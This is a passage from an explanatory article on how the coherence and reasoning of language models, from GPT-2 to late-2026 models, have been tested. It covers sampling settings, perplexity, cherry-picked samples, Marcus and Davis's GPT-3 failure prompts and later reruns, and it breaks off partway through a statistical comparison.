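# How the coherence and reasoning of language models have been tested, and whether early results hold for newer models

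## What do coherence and reasoning mean, and how does a language model produce text?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. By repeating this prediction, it can write essays, computer code and answers to questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since 2019, when OpenAI published samples from a model called GPT-2, people have tried to find out how well these programs write and whether they can reason. They have read samples of the output, asked trick questions, and scored the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

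Many of the best-known conclusions are about models long since replaced, and it is often unclear whether those conclusions hold for newer models. Judging this requires some knowledge of how a model produces text, because some of the oddities in early samples came from the settings people used to generate them, and a different setting would have removed them.

### From a prompt to a sample

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-word German title that splits into 27. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to one. In training,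 a program runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities.

The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. A language model can answer a question in the prompt just by predicting what comes next. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", "Charles" is a likely next token because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" becomes likely.

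In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a next-token distribution, the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real model would also spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens. The first column of figures below lists the example's probabilities, and the other two show how two common settings change them.

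| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and the probability of token i at temperature t is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t)

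This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 0.5, the power is 2. The squares are 0.1936, 0.1089, 0.0225 and 0.0064, which add up to 0.3314, and dividing each square by that sum gives the second column. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At temperature 2, "all" would fall to 0.35 and "that" would rise to 0.15. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call this greedy prediction "deterministic", meaning that the same prompt should give the same text each time.

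Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "all" and "the" have a combined probability of 0.77, so the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57.

To draw a token, the computer lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, picks a random number in that range, and chooses the token whose segment contains the number. If the number is 0.80, it chooses "your" at temperature 1 but "the" under either of the other settings. The computer adds the token to the prompt, the model computes a new distribution, and the process repeats until the text ends. Each run produces one sample, drawn with different random numbers. An odd token near the beginning of a sample affects everything after it.

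Early work showed how much the settings matter. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the same prompt and generated continuations in different ways. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, which they attribute to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but have a meaningful combined probability. If the tail held one per cent of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one token from it.

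Top-k removes the tail, but a fixed k suits some contexts badly because the number of suitable next words can range from one to hundreds. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it would keep "all", "the" and "your" in the example above.

The type of model matters too. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and it continues whatever text it receives. It may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, and a tester who expected an answer could mistake this for ignorance. A chat model is a base model that its developers have trained further on instructions and good responses to them, so that it does what a user asks. A reasoning model has had extra training in writing a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps,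 before it answers.

### Perplexity

The oldest way to score a language model involves no writing at all. The tester takes a text that a person wrote and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, and perplexity turns that product into an average per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

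Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a single token with a very low probability can raise it sharply. If the third token had received 0.001, the perplexity would have been 13.4.

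GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6. LAMBADA is a set of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives human perplexity as about 1 to 2. Perplexities are comparable only when they are calculated on the same text divided into the same units, since an average per word differs from an average per character.

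Perplexity is also a poor measure of how well a model writes. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetitive generated text had lower perplexity than human prose, because repetition is easy to predict. They concluded that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, and that minimizing perplexity makes the text worse.

### Three senses of coherence

People who call a model coherent may mean that the parts of its text fit together, that it gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, or that its answers to different questions are consistent with one another. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

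Textual coherence means that the parts of a single text fit together and do not contradict one another. For example, a model asked for the life of an invented painter might write a fluent page in which she is born in 1890 and turns forty in 1930. On a second run, it might write that she was born in 1902. Asked separately how old she was in 1930, it might answer "thirty-five", which fits neither page. Each page is coherent on its own, but the three outputs contradict one another.

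A model is consistent across runs if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Beam search involves no chance, so the prompt that produced the loops should lead to the same useless repetition every time. Setting the temperature to zero can likewise make a model look consistent without making it any better.

Logical consistency means that the answers to different but related questions can all be true together. For example, a very weak model that can only answer "yes" or "no" might agree in one conversation that the Danube is longer than the Rhine and that the Rhine is shorter than the Danube, then deny both in the next. Its answers are logically consistent within each conversation, even though they contradict each other between conversations and the model could not write a coherent page.

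In a less obvious failure of logical consistency, a model may give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, but still pick the ungrammatical one when asked which is better. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested grammar in two ways. The first test asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The second compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second test.

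### Right answers and sound routes

Readers are often inclined to assume that fluent writing reflects sound thinking. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes knowing the rules and regularities of a language from being able to use it in real situations. It found that the models of that time were near-human at the first in English but uneven at the second. That assessment is now dated, but the distinction is still useful because a test of one ability can easily be mistaken for a test of the other.

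In testing, reasoning means reaching an answer that depends on several linked steps. For example, if a train leaves at 9:40 and takes two hours and 35 minutes, can a passenger catch a connection at 12:10? Answering requires working out the arrival time, 12:15, and comparing it with the connection time, which shows that the answer is no. But a coin toss would also give "no" half the time, and someone who wrongly took the journey to last three hours would get an arrival time of 12:40 and answer "no" too. A test that scores only final answers would mark each "no" as correct, however it was reached.

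Real models have used shortcuts of this sort. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2019 finding about BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied partly on word overlap, and tended to answer yes if all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule works for many pairs but fails for "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". The more of a test's questions such a rule can answer, the lower the test's construct validity, meaning how well it measures the ability it is named for.

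A sound method need not be the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf compare a program that has memorised a huge table of sums with a network that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. They argue that only the network can add, because only its method works on new numbers. They also describe the reverse of BERT's case, in which a network had a sound method but for a time gave wrong answers. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) and found that a general method had already formed while memorised answers were still interfering with it.

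### What a failure can show

When a model gets a question wrong, a tester may claim that this model failed with this prompt and these settings. A stronger claim is that the model lacks the ability, so no fair prompt or setting would bring it out. The strongest claim is that models of this kind cannot have the ability, no matter how large they are or how well they are trained. A single transcript can prove only the first claim.

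Chat models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The error seems to come more from the form of the input than from poor reasoning, so it reveals little about the model's ability to count items it can access directly.

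Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Failing a test does not establish that a model lacks a capacity, and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, passing a single test does not establish that it has one.

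This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, because a defender can always suppose that the model had the ability but something blocked it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore calls for independent evidence of the obstacle. The best evidence comes from removing the suspected obstacle and leaving the rest of the test unchanged. An earlier study had found that people were better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. The researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced, so it had been wrong to conclude that they lacked the ability.

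A claim about a whole kind of model needs an argument about how that kind works. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes one from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued that people can recover from a slip in grammar if they get more time, but that "further time and resources are of no use" to language models. A mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal seems to support him, but only for models that must answer at once. They showed that a transformer, the type of neural network used in GPT-2 and its successors, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, the computation that yields one token. A model runs another pass for every token it writes, so a chain of thought extends what it can compute.

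Experiments that Millière and Rathkopf collect support this. Allowing a reasoning model more tokens for its chain of thought raised its scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Katzir had slips in grammar in mind, and a closer case to those is an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and needs larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same sentence, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

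### From GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

| Date | Model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | base model, 1.5 billion parameters |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | base model, 175 billion parameters |
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 | chat model |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | chat model |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | reasoning model |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | reasoning built into a general chat product |
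| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | among the strongest public models |

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It was built at a time when scaling laws, which relate a model's size to how well it predicts text, gave reason to expect gains from larger models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it mostly by putting solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without any further training. The most useful dividing line between early and later models is the autumn of 2024. Before then, models usually wrote out their steps only if the prompt led them to, whereas o1-preview and its successors were trained to do so.

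The last row of the table covers less than two weeks. Anthropic dates *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) to 9 November. On 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its combined index of benchmarks, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google published Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) the next day.

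In September, the same firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, 61 points on that index, but the November ranking gave it about 57. The firm most likely changed the tests in between, so the two scores are not directly comparable, even though they are only two months apart.

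## What could the first published samples show?

Most readers first saw GPT-2's writing in eight samples that OpenAI published in its announcement of 14 February 2019. A person wrote the opening of each sample, GPT-2 wrote the rest, and a label gave the number of tries. The best-known sample, labelled "10 tries", opens with a report that a scientist has found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it for nine paragraphs in newspaper style, with a biologist called Jorge Pérez who stays in the story to the end.

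All eight published texts contain slips:

| Opening | Tries | A slip in GPT-2's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorns in the Andes | 10 | The unicorns have a "distinctive horn" and are also "four-horned" |
| Theft of a train carriage with nuclear material | 1 | The thief took the material from a university site |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 | The description of her hoodie appears twice |
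| OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 | 1 | There is a caption for a figure that does not exist |
| Legolas and Gimli attack the orcs | 1 | Gimli was in the thick of the battle but took no part in it |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 | One view has "everything" and "nothing" to do with the South |
| Speech by a robot John F. Kennedy | 25 | A human brain measures about one and a half cubic centimetres |
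| Recycling is bad for the world | 25 | One sentence lists "packaging materials" four times |

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had chosen the samples by hand. It called this "meta-cherry-picking" but thought the samples were "not too unrepresentative". GPT-2 seemed to produce reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on technical or obscure topics. OpenAI also listed typical failures: repetition, sudden changes of topic, and mistakes about the physical world, such as fires burning under water.

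Few outsiders could check any of this by generating their own samples. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of GPT-2's four sizes, and did not release the largest, which had produced the eight samples, until November 2019.

### The effect of selection

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's samples for some prompt are good. A single sample is bad with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples are all bad with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one good sample in k tries is

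1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this probability is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, so a model that writes badly nine times out of ten will usually produce at least one good page in ten attempts.

| Share of samples that are good | 1 try | 10 tries | 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | 93% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

One good page is therefore weak evidence about the typical page. Knowing the number of tries helps, but less than one might expect. If OpenAI stopped at the first unicorn story it liked, on the tenth try, the best estimate of p, the chance that any one try produces a story that good, is one in ten, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 400 to one in three. If it drew ten stories and kept the best, the published one represents roughly the top tenth of what GPT-2 wrote for that prompt.

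Across the eight prompts, 70 tries produced eight published samples, or 11 per cent. Results varied widely by prompt. Three worked on the first try, while two others took 50 tries between them. The labels also leave out any prompts that OpenAI tried and dropped.

Readers then make their own selection. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, described this happening with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that gave many people their first access to GPT-3. Players could undo a reply and try again, or trim the end off a weak one. They tended to share the interesting transcripts, and other people passed on the most striking of those. One participant doubted that honest reporting would fully correct the impression this gave, because reading that 70 per cent of answers were wrong is different from seeing those answers.

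### What the unselected samples added

OpenAI also published samples that nobody had hand-picked, generated by the full GPT-2 model at three settings: temperature 1 with no truncation, temperature 0.7, and top-k with k = 40. Some were written without a prompt, and others continued web articles that GPT-2 had not seen in training. In May 2019, OpenAI released 250,000 samples without truncation and 250,000 with k = 40 for each of the four model sizes. This collection of about two million samples let anyone take a hundred at random and count how many were good.

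In one of these samples, the largest model continued an article about soldiers of the American Civil War with the life of a Captain Dall. He is born in 1829 "during the Revolution", joins the army at seven and, after years as a captain, is promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank. Each sentence reads well, and the errors appear only when a reader compares them.

The smallest model, given the same article, jumped from a soldier's career to a news report about Syria. Just before the jump, it produced the marker that separates documents in the training data. Stopping at this marker would have removed the change of topic, so the jump was partly due to how OpenAI generated the sample.

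Sampling settings also affected repetition. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen retrained the smallest GPT-2 on poems and printed some of its raw output. One sample begins as a passable poem about the sea and ends in dozens of near-identical lines about a love or a sorrow "that never will". Branwen found that a temperature of 0.7, the usual choice for prose, caused too many repeated lines in verse, and that 0.9 to 1 worked much better.

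### Did GPT-2 copy its text?

A coherent page is poor evidence that a model can write if the model copied it from its training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) checked GPT-2 for copying in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* They took 1,000 passages of 564 tokens each from web pages outside the model's training data, and had it continue each one for another 1,100 tokens. They then searched for each sequence of words from the model's output in its 7.7 billion words of training text and in the text that came before the sequence in the sample. They counted a sequence as novel if it appeared in neither.

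People also reuse common phrases, so the researchers made the same measurements on the human text that originally followed each passage. They also tested three smaller models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia.

The models' text was less original than human text over short sequences of words. In the Wikipedia experiments, 6 per cent of the word pairs in the human text were novel, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the models' text. For three-word sequences, 31 per cent were novel in the human text and 17 to 22 per cent in the models'. Beyond six words, the models, including GPT-2, produced more novel sequences than the human writers did. About 64 per cent of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, compared with 61 per cent of the human ones.

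But several of GPT-2's passages, each more than 1,000 words long, appeared word for word in the training data. The researchers suspected that models copy long passages mainly when a text occurs many times in training. The 100-word passages that the models copied did occur far more often than randomly chosen ones. OpenAI had also seen GPT-2 recite the Gettysburg Address, which appeared about 40 times in its training data. The model did this when it was given the first sentence and a half and always chose the most likely token.

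These results make it unlikely that GPT-2 simply copied the unicorn story, though only a search for that particular text could settle it. The method also cannot detect close paraphrases of training passages, because it counts them as novel.

McCoy and colleagues then examined words that GPT-2 had invented. About 96 per cent were well formed, such as "Brazilianisms", and 94 per cent fitted the grammar of the surrounding text. GPT-2 often did worse on meaning. When it made up an acronym and spelled it out, the acronym matched the full name in only 28 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent in human text. It also converted 1,240 pounds to 735 kilograms (the correct figure is about 562) and described a 4 ml tank that held 10.4 ml. So GPT-2 produced most of the grammar and many of the mistakes itself, rather than copying them.

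### The opposite error

A single sample can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. Branwen wrote of GPT-3 in a July 2020 tweet, quoted in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Branwen had nearly always found some prompt and settings that worked. A failure might be due to a badly worded prompt, an unsuitable setting or an unlucky sample.

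There was good evidence that prompts mattered. In one benchmark, GPT-3 had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It did no better than guessing in OpenAI's tests, but Branwen reported that better prompts raised its score above 70 per cent.

Arram Sabeti tried a simpler experiment in a July 2020 blog post, *GPT-3*. He asked for the beginning of a story with a fixed title and author, and changed only the line above them. The results were more polished when that line introduced an "award winning short story" than when it introduced a story from a fan fiction site. The fan fiction prompt also led to more spelling and grammar mistakes. A model trained to continue text can be expected to match the quality that the prompt suggests. Sabeti printed the first five stories for each of four prompts and judged them himself, so the comparison is only a demonstration. He also left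 out four of his 24 results because they were not stories, which introduced a little selection.

Alex Turner started a longer argument on LessWrong with *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an "interview" with GPT-3 held through AI Dungeon. He asked, for example, where a bullet fired straight up would go without gravity. He noted when he had asked for a second answer. He later added that AI Dungeon took its first reply from GPT-2, so testers could not always be sure which model they were testing.

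Participants interpreted the same mixed results in opposite ways. One gave GPT-3 a puzzle about invented creatures called blargs and schminkies, and was delighted with the first reply, but several further tries gave nonsense. He concluded that GPT-3 was fully capable of the logic but was imitating a foolish person. A sceptic argued that a system with a real reasoning process would not vary so much between good answers and gibberish. Another participant replied that GPT-3 draws its words at random, so one unlucky word can spoil an answer even when the model gave a good outcome a high probability. This participant thought the dispute depended on what "capable" meant. GPT-3 was too unreliable to be capable of reasoning in the sense that a driverless car must be capable of driving. But it could be capable in the weaker sense of giving correct steps a higher probability than incorrect ones far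 more often than chance would explain.

The weaker sense needs a comparison with chance. One participant in the debate asked how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each, and got the answer "8" only after about 20 tries. A program that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of producing 8 at least once in 20 tries. The successful reply, "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8," was also strange. Another participant presented the question as a textbook exercise and got the right answer with a sensible explanation. The first half of Branwen's rule, that a success proves knowledge, therefore holds only if luck is an unlikely explanation.

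### The dispute over "best of"

GPT-3's paid interface had a "best of" option, which drew several answers and returned the one with the highest overall probability. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Branwen argued that critics who didn't use it could make the model look worse than it was. At temperature 0, a bad prompt might give the same wrong answer every time, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one.

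This can happen because the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose an answer starts with "There" with probability 0.5 and with "Eight" with probability 0.4. "There" might lead to many different sentences, none with an overall probability above 0.15, while "Eight" is followed by a full stop nine times out of ten, which gives "Eight." an overall probability of 0.36. Sampling at temperature 0 starts with "There" and may produce a wrong sentence. Ranking compares complete answers, so it picks "Eight."

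Another participant objected that anyone who used ranking was testing a different algorithm. That is correct, and it is a good reason to report the settings with every score, but it does not make ranking a form of cheating. Suppose one sample in ten is right. A batch of 20 will contain a right answer 88 per cent of the time, and a person who knows the answer can pick it out. A program that chose blindly from the batch would be right only 10 per cent of the time. If ranking does much better than that, the improvement must come from the model's own probabilities. The same participant suggested saving the rejected answers too, so that readers could judge the model without the ranking.

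### When failure becomes evidence

The second half of Branwen's rule is correct, since no number of failures can rule out success with a prompt that nobody has tried. But without limits, it would make any claim of hidden ability impossible to refute, whatever the system. A program that picked tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would write a given ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, yet no one would say that the program knows the answer. A prompt can also give the answer away. A claim of hidden ability is therefore testable only if it limits the number of samples and how much help the prompt may contain.

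Within such limits, repeated failures are evidence that the success rate is low. If n independent samples from one prompt contain no success, then with 95 per cent confidence the success rate for that prompt is below about 3/n, so a hundred failures put it below 3 per cent. A hundred repetitions at temperature 0 would count as only one sample, because they are not independent.

Testing for the ability itself requires trying different prompts. Suppose that, if the model has the ability, each new prompt has a probability q of bringing it out. By Bayes' rule, m failures in a row multiply the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − q)^m. With q = 0.3, ten failures multiply the odds by 0.028, so a tester who began with even odds should now put the probability at about 3 per cent. With q = 0.01, the factor is 0.90, and the probability falls only to about 47 per cent.

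Testers can roughly estimate q by using the same approaches on an ability that the model certainly has. The approaches should also differ in what could go wrong with them. Ten rewordings of a spelling question amount to little more than one attempt, because they all leave the letters hidden inside tokens. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis ran 148 of their 157 tests at two different settings, but this helped only a little for the same reason. The second setting guarded against one kind of bad luck, but a poor choice of words would have affected both runs.

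Branwen's own experiments included a more convincing failure, on the task of parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Branwen looked at the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two possible answers, so the result did not depend on which answer happened to be sampled. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many solved examples the prompt contained. This was good evidence that GPT-3 could not learn parity from examples in that format, though it left open whether the model could do the task step by step.

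### How much elicitation still matters

Elicitation, the choice of prompts, settings and tools that brings out what a model can do, still has large effects on models from 2026. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when a request is vague. Seven models did so in at most 11 per cent of cases, and the larger ones had no consistent advantage. When the researchers added a prompt that encouraged questions, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, rose from 1.6 to 38.4 per cent on requests with an unclear purpose. They described the ability as "suppressed rather than absent". That seems right for asking questions at all, but the prompt did not make the model's questions more useful, and the researchers turned to further training for that.

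*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) compared models' responses to ordinary tasks and direct requests. It looked for events that break normal cause and effect, such as supernatural ones, in stories and in solutions to problems. When the researchers explicitly asked for such events, three models produced them 80 to 87 per cent of the time. The study recommends that future tests fix the number of samples and the definition of success in advance, which would also prevent either side from changing the criteria after a failure.

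Technical details that users never see can matter just as much. Chat models are built to use a template, a set of markers around each message that shows who is speaking. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that when four models ran with a bare version of the template, their share of correct answers fell from between 26 and 46 per cent to between 0 and 11 per cent. But another of the study's scores rose by as much as 0.26, so a tester who looked only at that score might have thought the models had improved.

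For reasoning models, elicitation also includes the amount of computation allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers. The researchers regard the results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computation can achieve. More elaborate search methods, or a different scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), might raise the scores further. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the extra computation helped only a little. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the automatic grader had stopped registering improvements, or the scaffold did not suit the task.

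## What happened when old failure prompts were given to newer models?

The simplest way to check whether an old failure persists is to give a newer model the same prompt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a set of prompts for GPT-2, and he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis added many more for GPT-3. Other people then tried the prompts on later models several times, partly to find out whether the failures showed a lasting weakness or were specific to one model.

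### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

In January 2020, Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. He praised GPT-2's fluency, its ability to stay on topic and its tolerance of typing errors. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it also gave the right language for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. But it was right for only one of five less obvious places. For example, it gave "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg.

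GPT-2 also failed at very simple sums. When Marcus gave it a prompt in which one trophy was added to two on a table, it gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Its accuracy was about 20.6 per cent on a small pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented a month earlier.

Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an idea associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience with very little built in. GPT-2 started with almost no knowledge of grammar, objects, space or time, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus concluded from its mistakes that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. His examples showed that GPT-2 was unreliable, but they couldn't show that a larger model of the same kind would be too, which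 an investor would need to know.

He also noticed that GPT-2's answers to almost every question "vary wildly, in one trial to the next". This affects every rerun described below, because a prompt that failed once can get a correct answer on another try even if the model has not improved.

### The 157 tests of GPT-3

GPT-3 appeared a few months later. Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for access and did not get it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In August 2020, they published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to each other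 but nothing about the world.

They also posted all 157 tests, which they had graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. The 45 per cent success rate does not measure common sense, and Marcus and Davis themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and dropped those it answered reasonably, without recording how many.

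Some of the grades are also debatable. One prompt describes a restaurant customer who has no spoon and tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the customer was already behaving oddly in the prompt, and a model that continues text might well add more odd behaviour.

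The settings made a large difference. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 0.7 with nucleus sampling and a penalty on repeated words. In the first 135 tests on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 41 of 68 runs at temperature 0 (60 per cent), but only 19 of 67 at the other setting (28 per cent). Part of the gap may come from the grading, since Marcus and Davis did not penalise the repetition that was common at temperature 0.

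Two of the six failures in the magazine were on prompts that GPT-3 had got right at the other temperature setting. One was about a dining table, and at temperature 0.7 GPT-3 had said to take the table apart. The other asks why it was a bad idea to stir lemonade with a cigarette. The printed answer digressed to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature 0 GPT-3 said that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted.

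### The reruns

By early 2022, OpenAI had replaced the original GPT-3 with versions that it had trained further to follow instructions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes how the economist Gary Smith came across the difference. In January, he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It answered yes twice and no once, and once asked whether he had a TV. In March, he asked twice and got the same sensible "no" both times. GPT-3 now also gave sensible answers to the dining table and cigarette prompts.

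Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were writing answers by hand because some replies improved overnight. One day, GPT-3 would not choose between a match and a bat for starting a campfire, and the next day it chose the match. OpenAI denied employing people to edit answers, and Smith withdrew the claim. A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that GPT-3's answers varied between attempts. He asked the campfire question several times in a row and got several different answers, one of which allowed either a match or a bat.

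Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a more deliberate comparison that June in *My Bet*. He gave a newer GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and the six published prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Davis and Marcus replied within days in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), for which they reran their own collection of prompts. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, a user of the LessWrong forum gave it all 15 of Alexander's prompts.

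| Rerun | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 failures of GPT-2 | 5 clearly right, 2 arguable, 2 wrong |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 failures of the original GPT-3 | 4 right, 1 half right, 1 wrong |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | text-davinci-002, a newer GPT-3 | 80 from the full collection | 40 right, 8 flawed, 32 wrong |
| LessWrong user, 2023 | GPT-4 | Alexander's 15 | 15 right |

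Alexander thought that the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. For example, GPT-3 still had someone from Trenton, New Jersey, speak fluent Spanish. But Americans rarely tell one another that they are fluent in English, so a person who boasts of being fluent in a language may well mean Spanish. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

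Davis and Marcus were less impressed. They agreed that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject better, but its success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. It also failed some prompts that the older model had passed. When given "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join," GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs in 2020, but the newer model counted five in 2022.

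### Did GPT-3 improve between 2020 and 2022?

The rise from 71 of 157 to 40 of 80 is 4.8 percentage points. If every run were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.452 × 0.548/157 + 0.5 × 0.5/80) = 0.069

and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 9 points worse to 18 points better. These totals are therefore compatible with a modest decline, no change, or a substantial improvement.

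The 157 tests carry less information than 157 separate questions would, because most of the 2020 results come in pairs from the same prompt, and many prompts are variations on one situation, such as four ways to eat soup without a spoon.

There is a more serious problem with the comparison. The 2020 total mixes two temperatures, but Davis and Marcus ran the 2022 tests only at 0.7. Their published grades make it possible to separate the two. For the first 39 prompts on the 2022 list, the results were as follows. (Summers-Stay had run one of the 39 only at temperature 0.)

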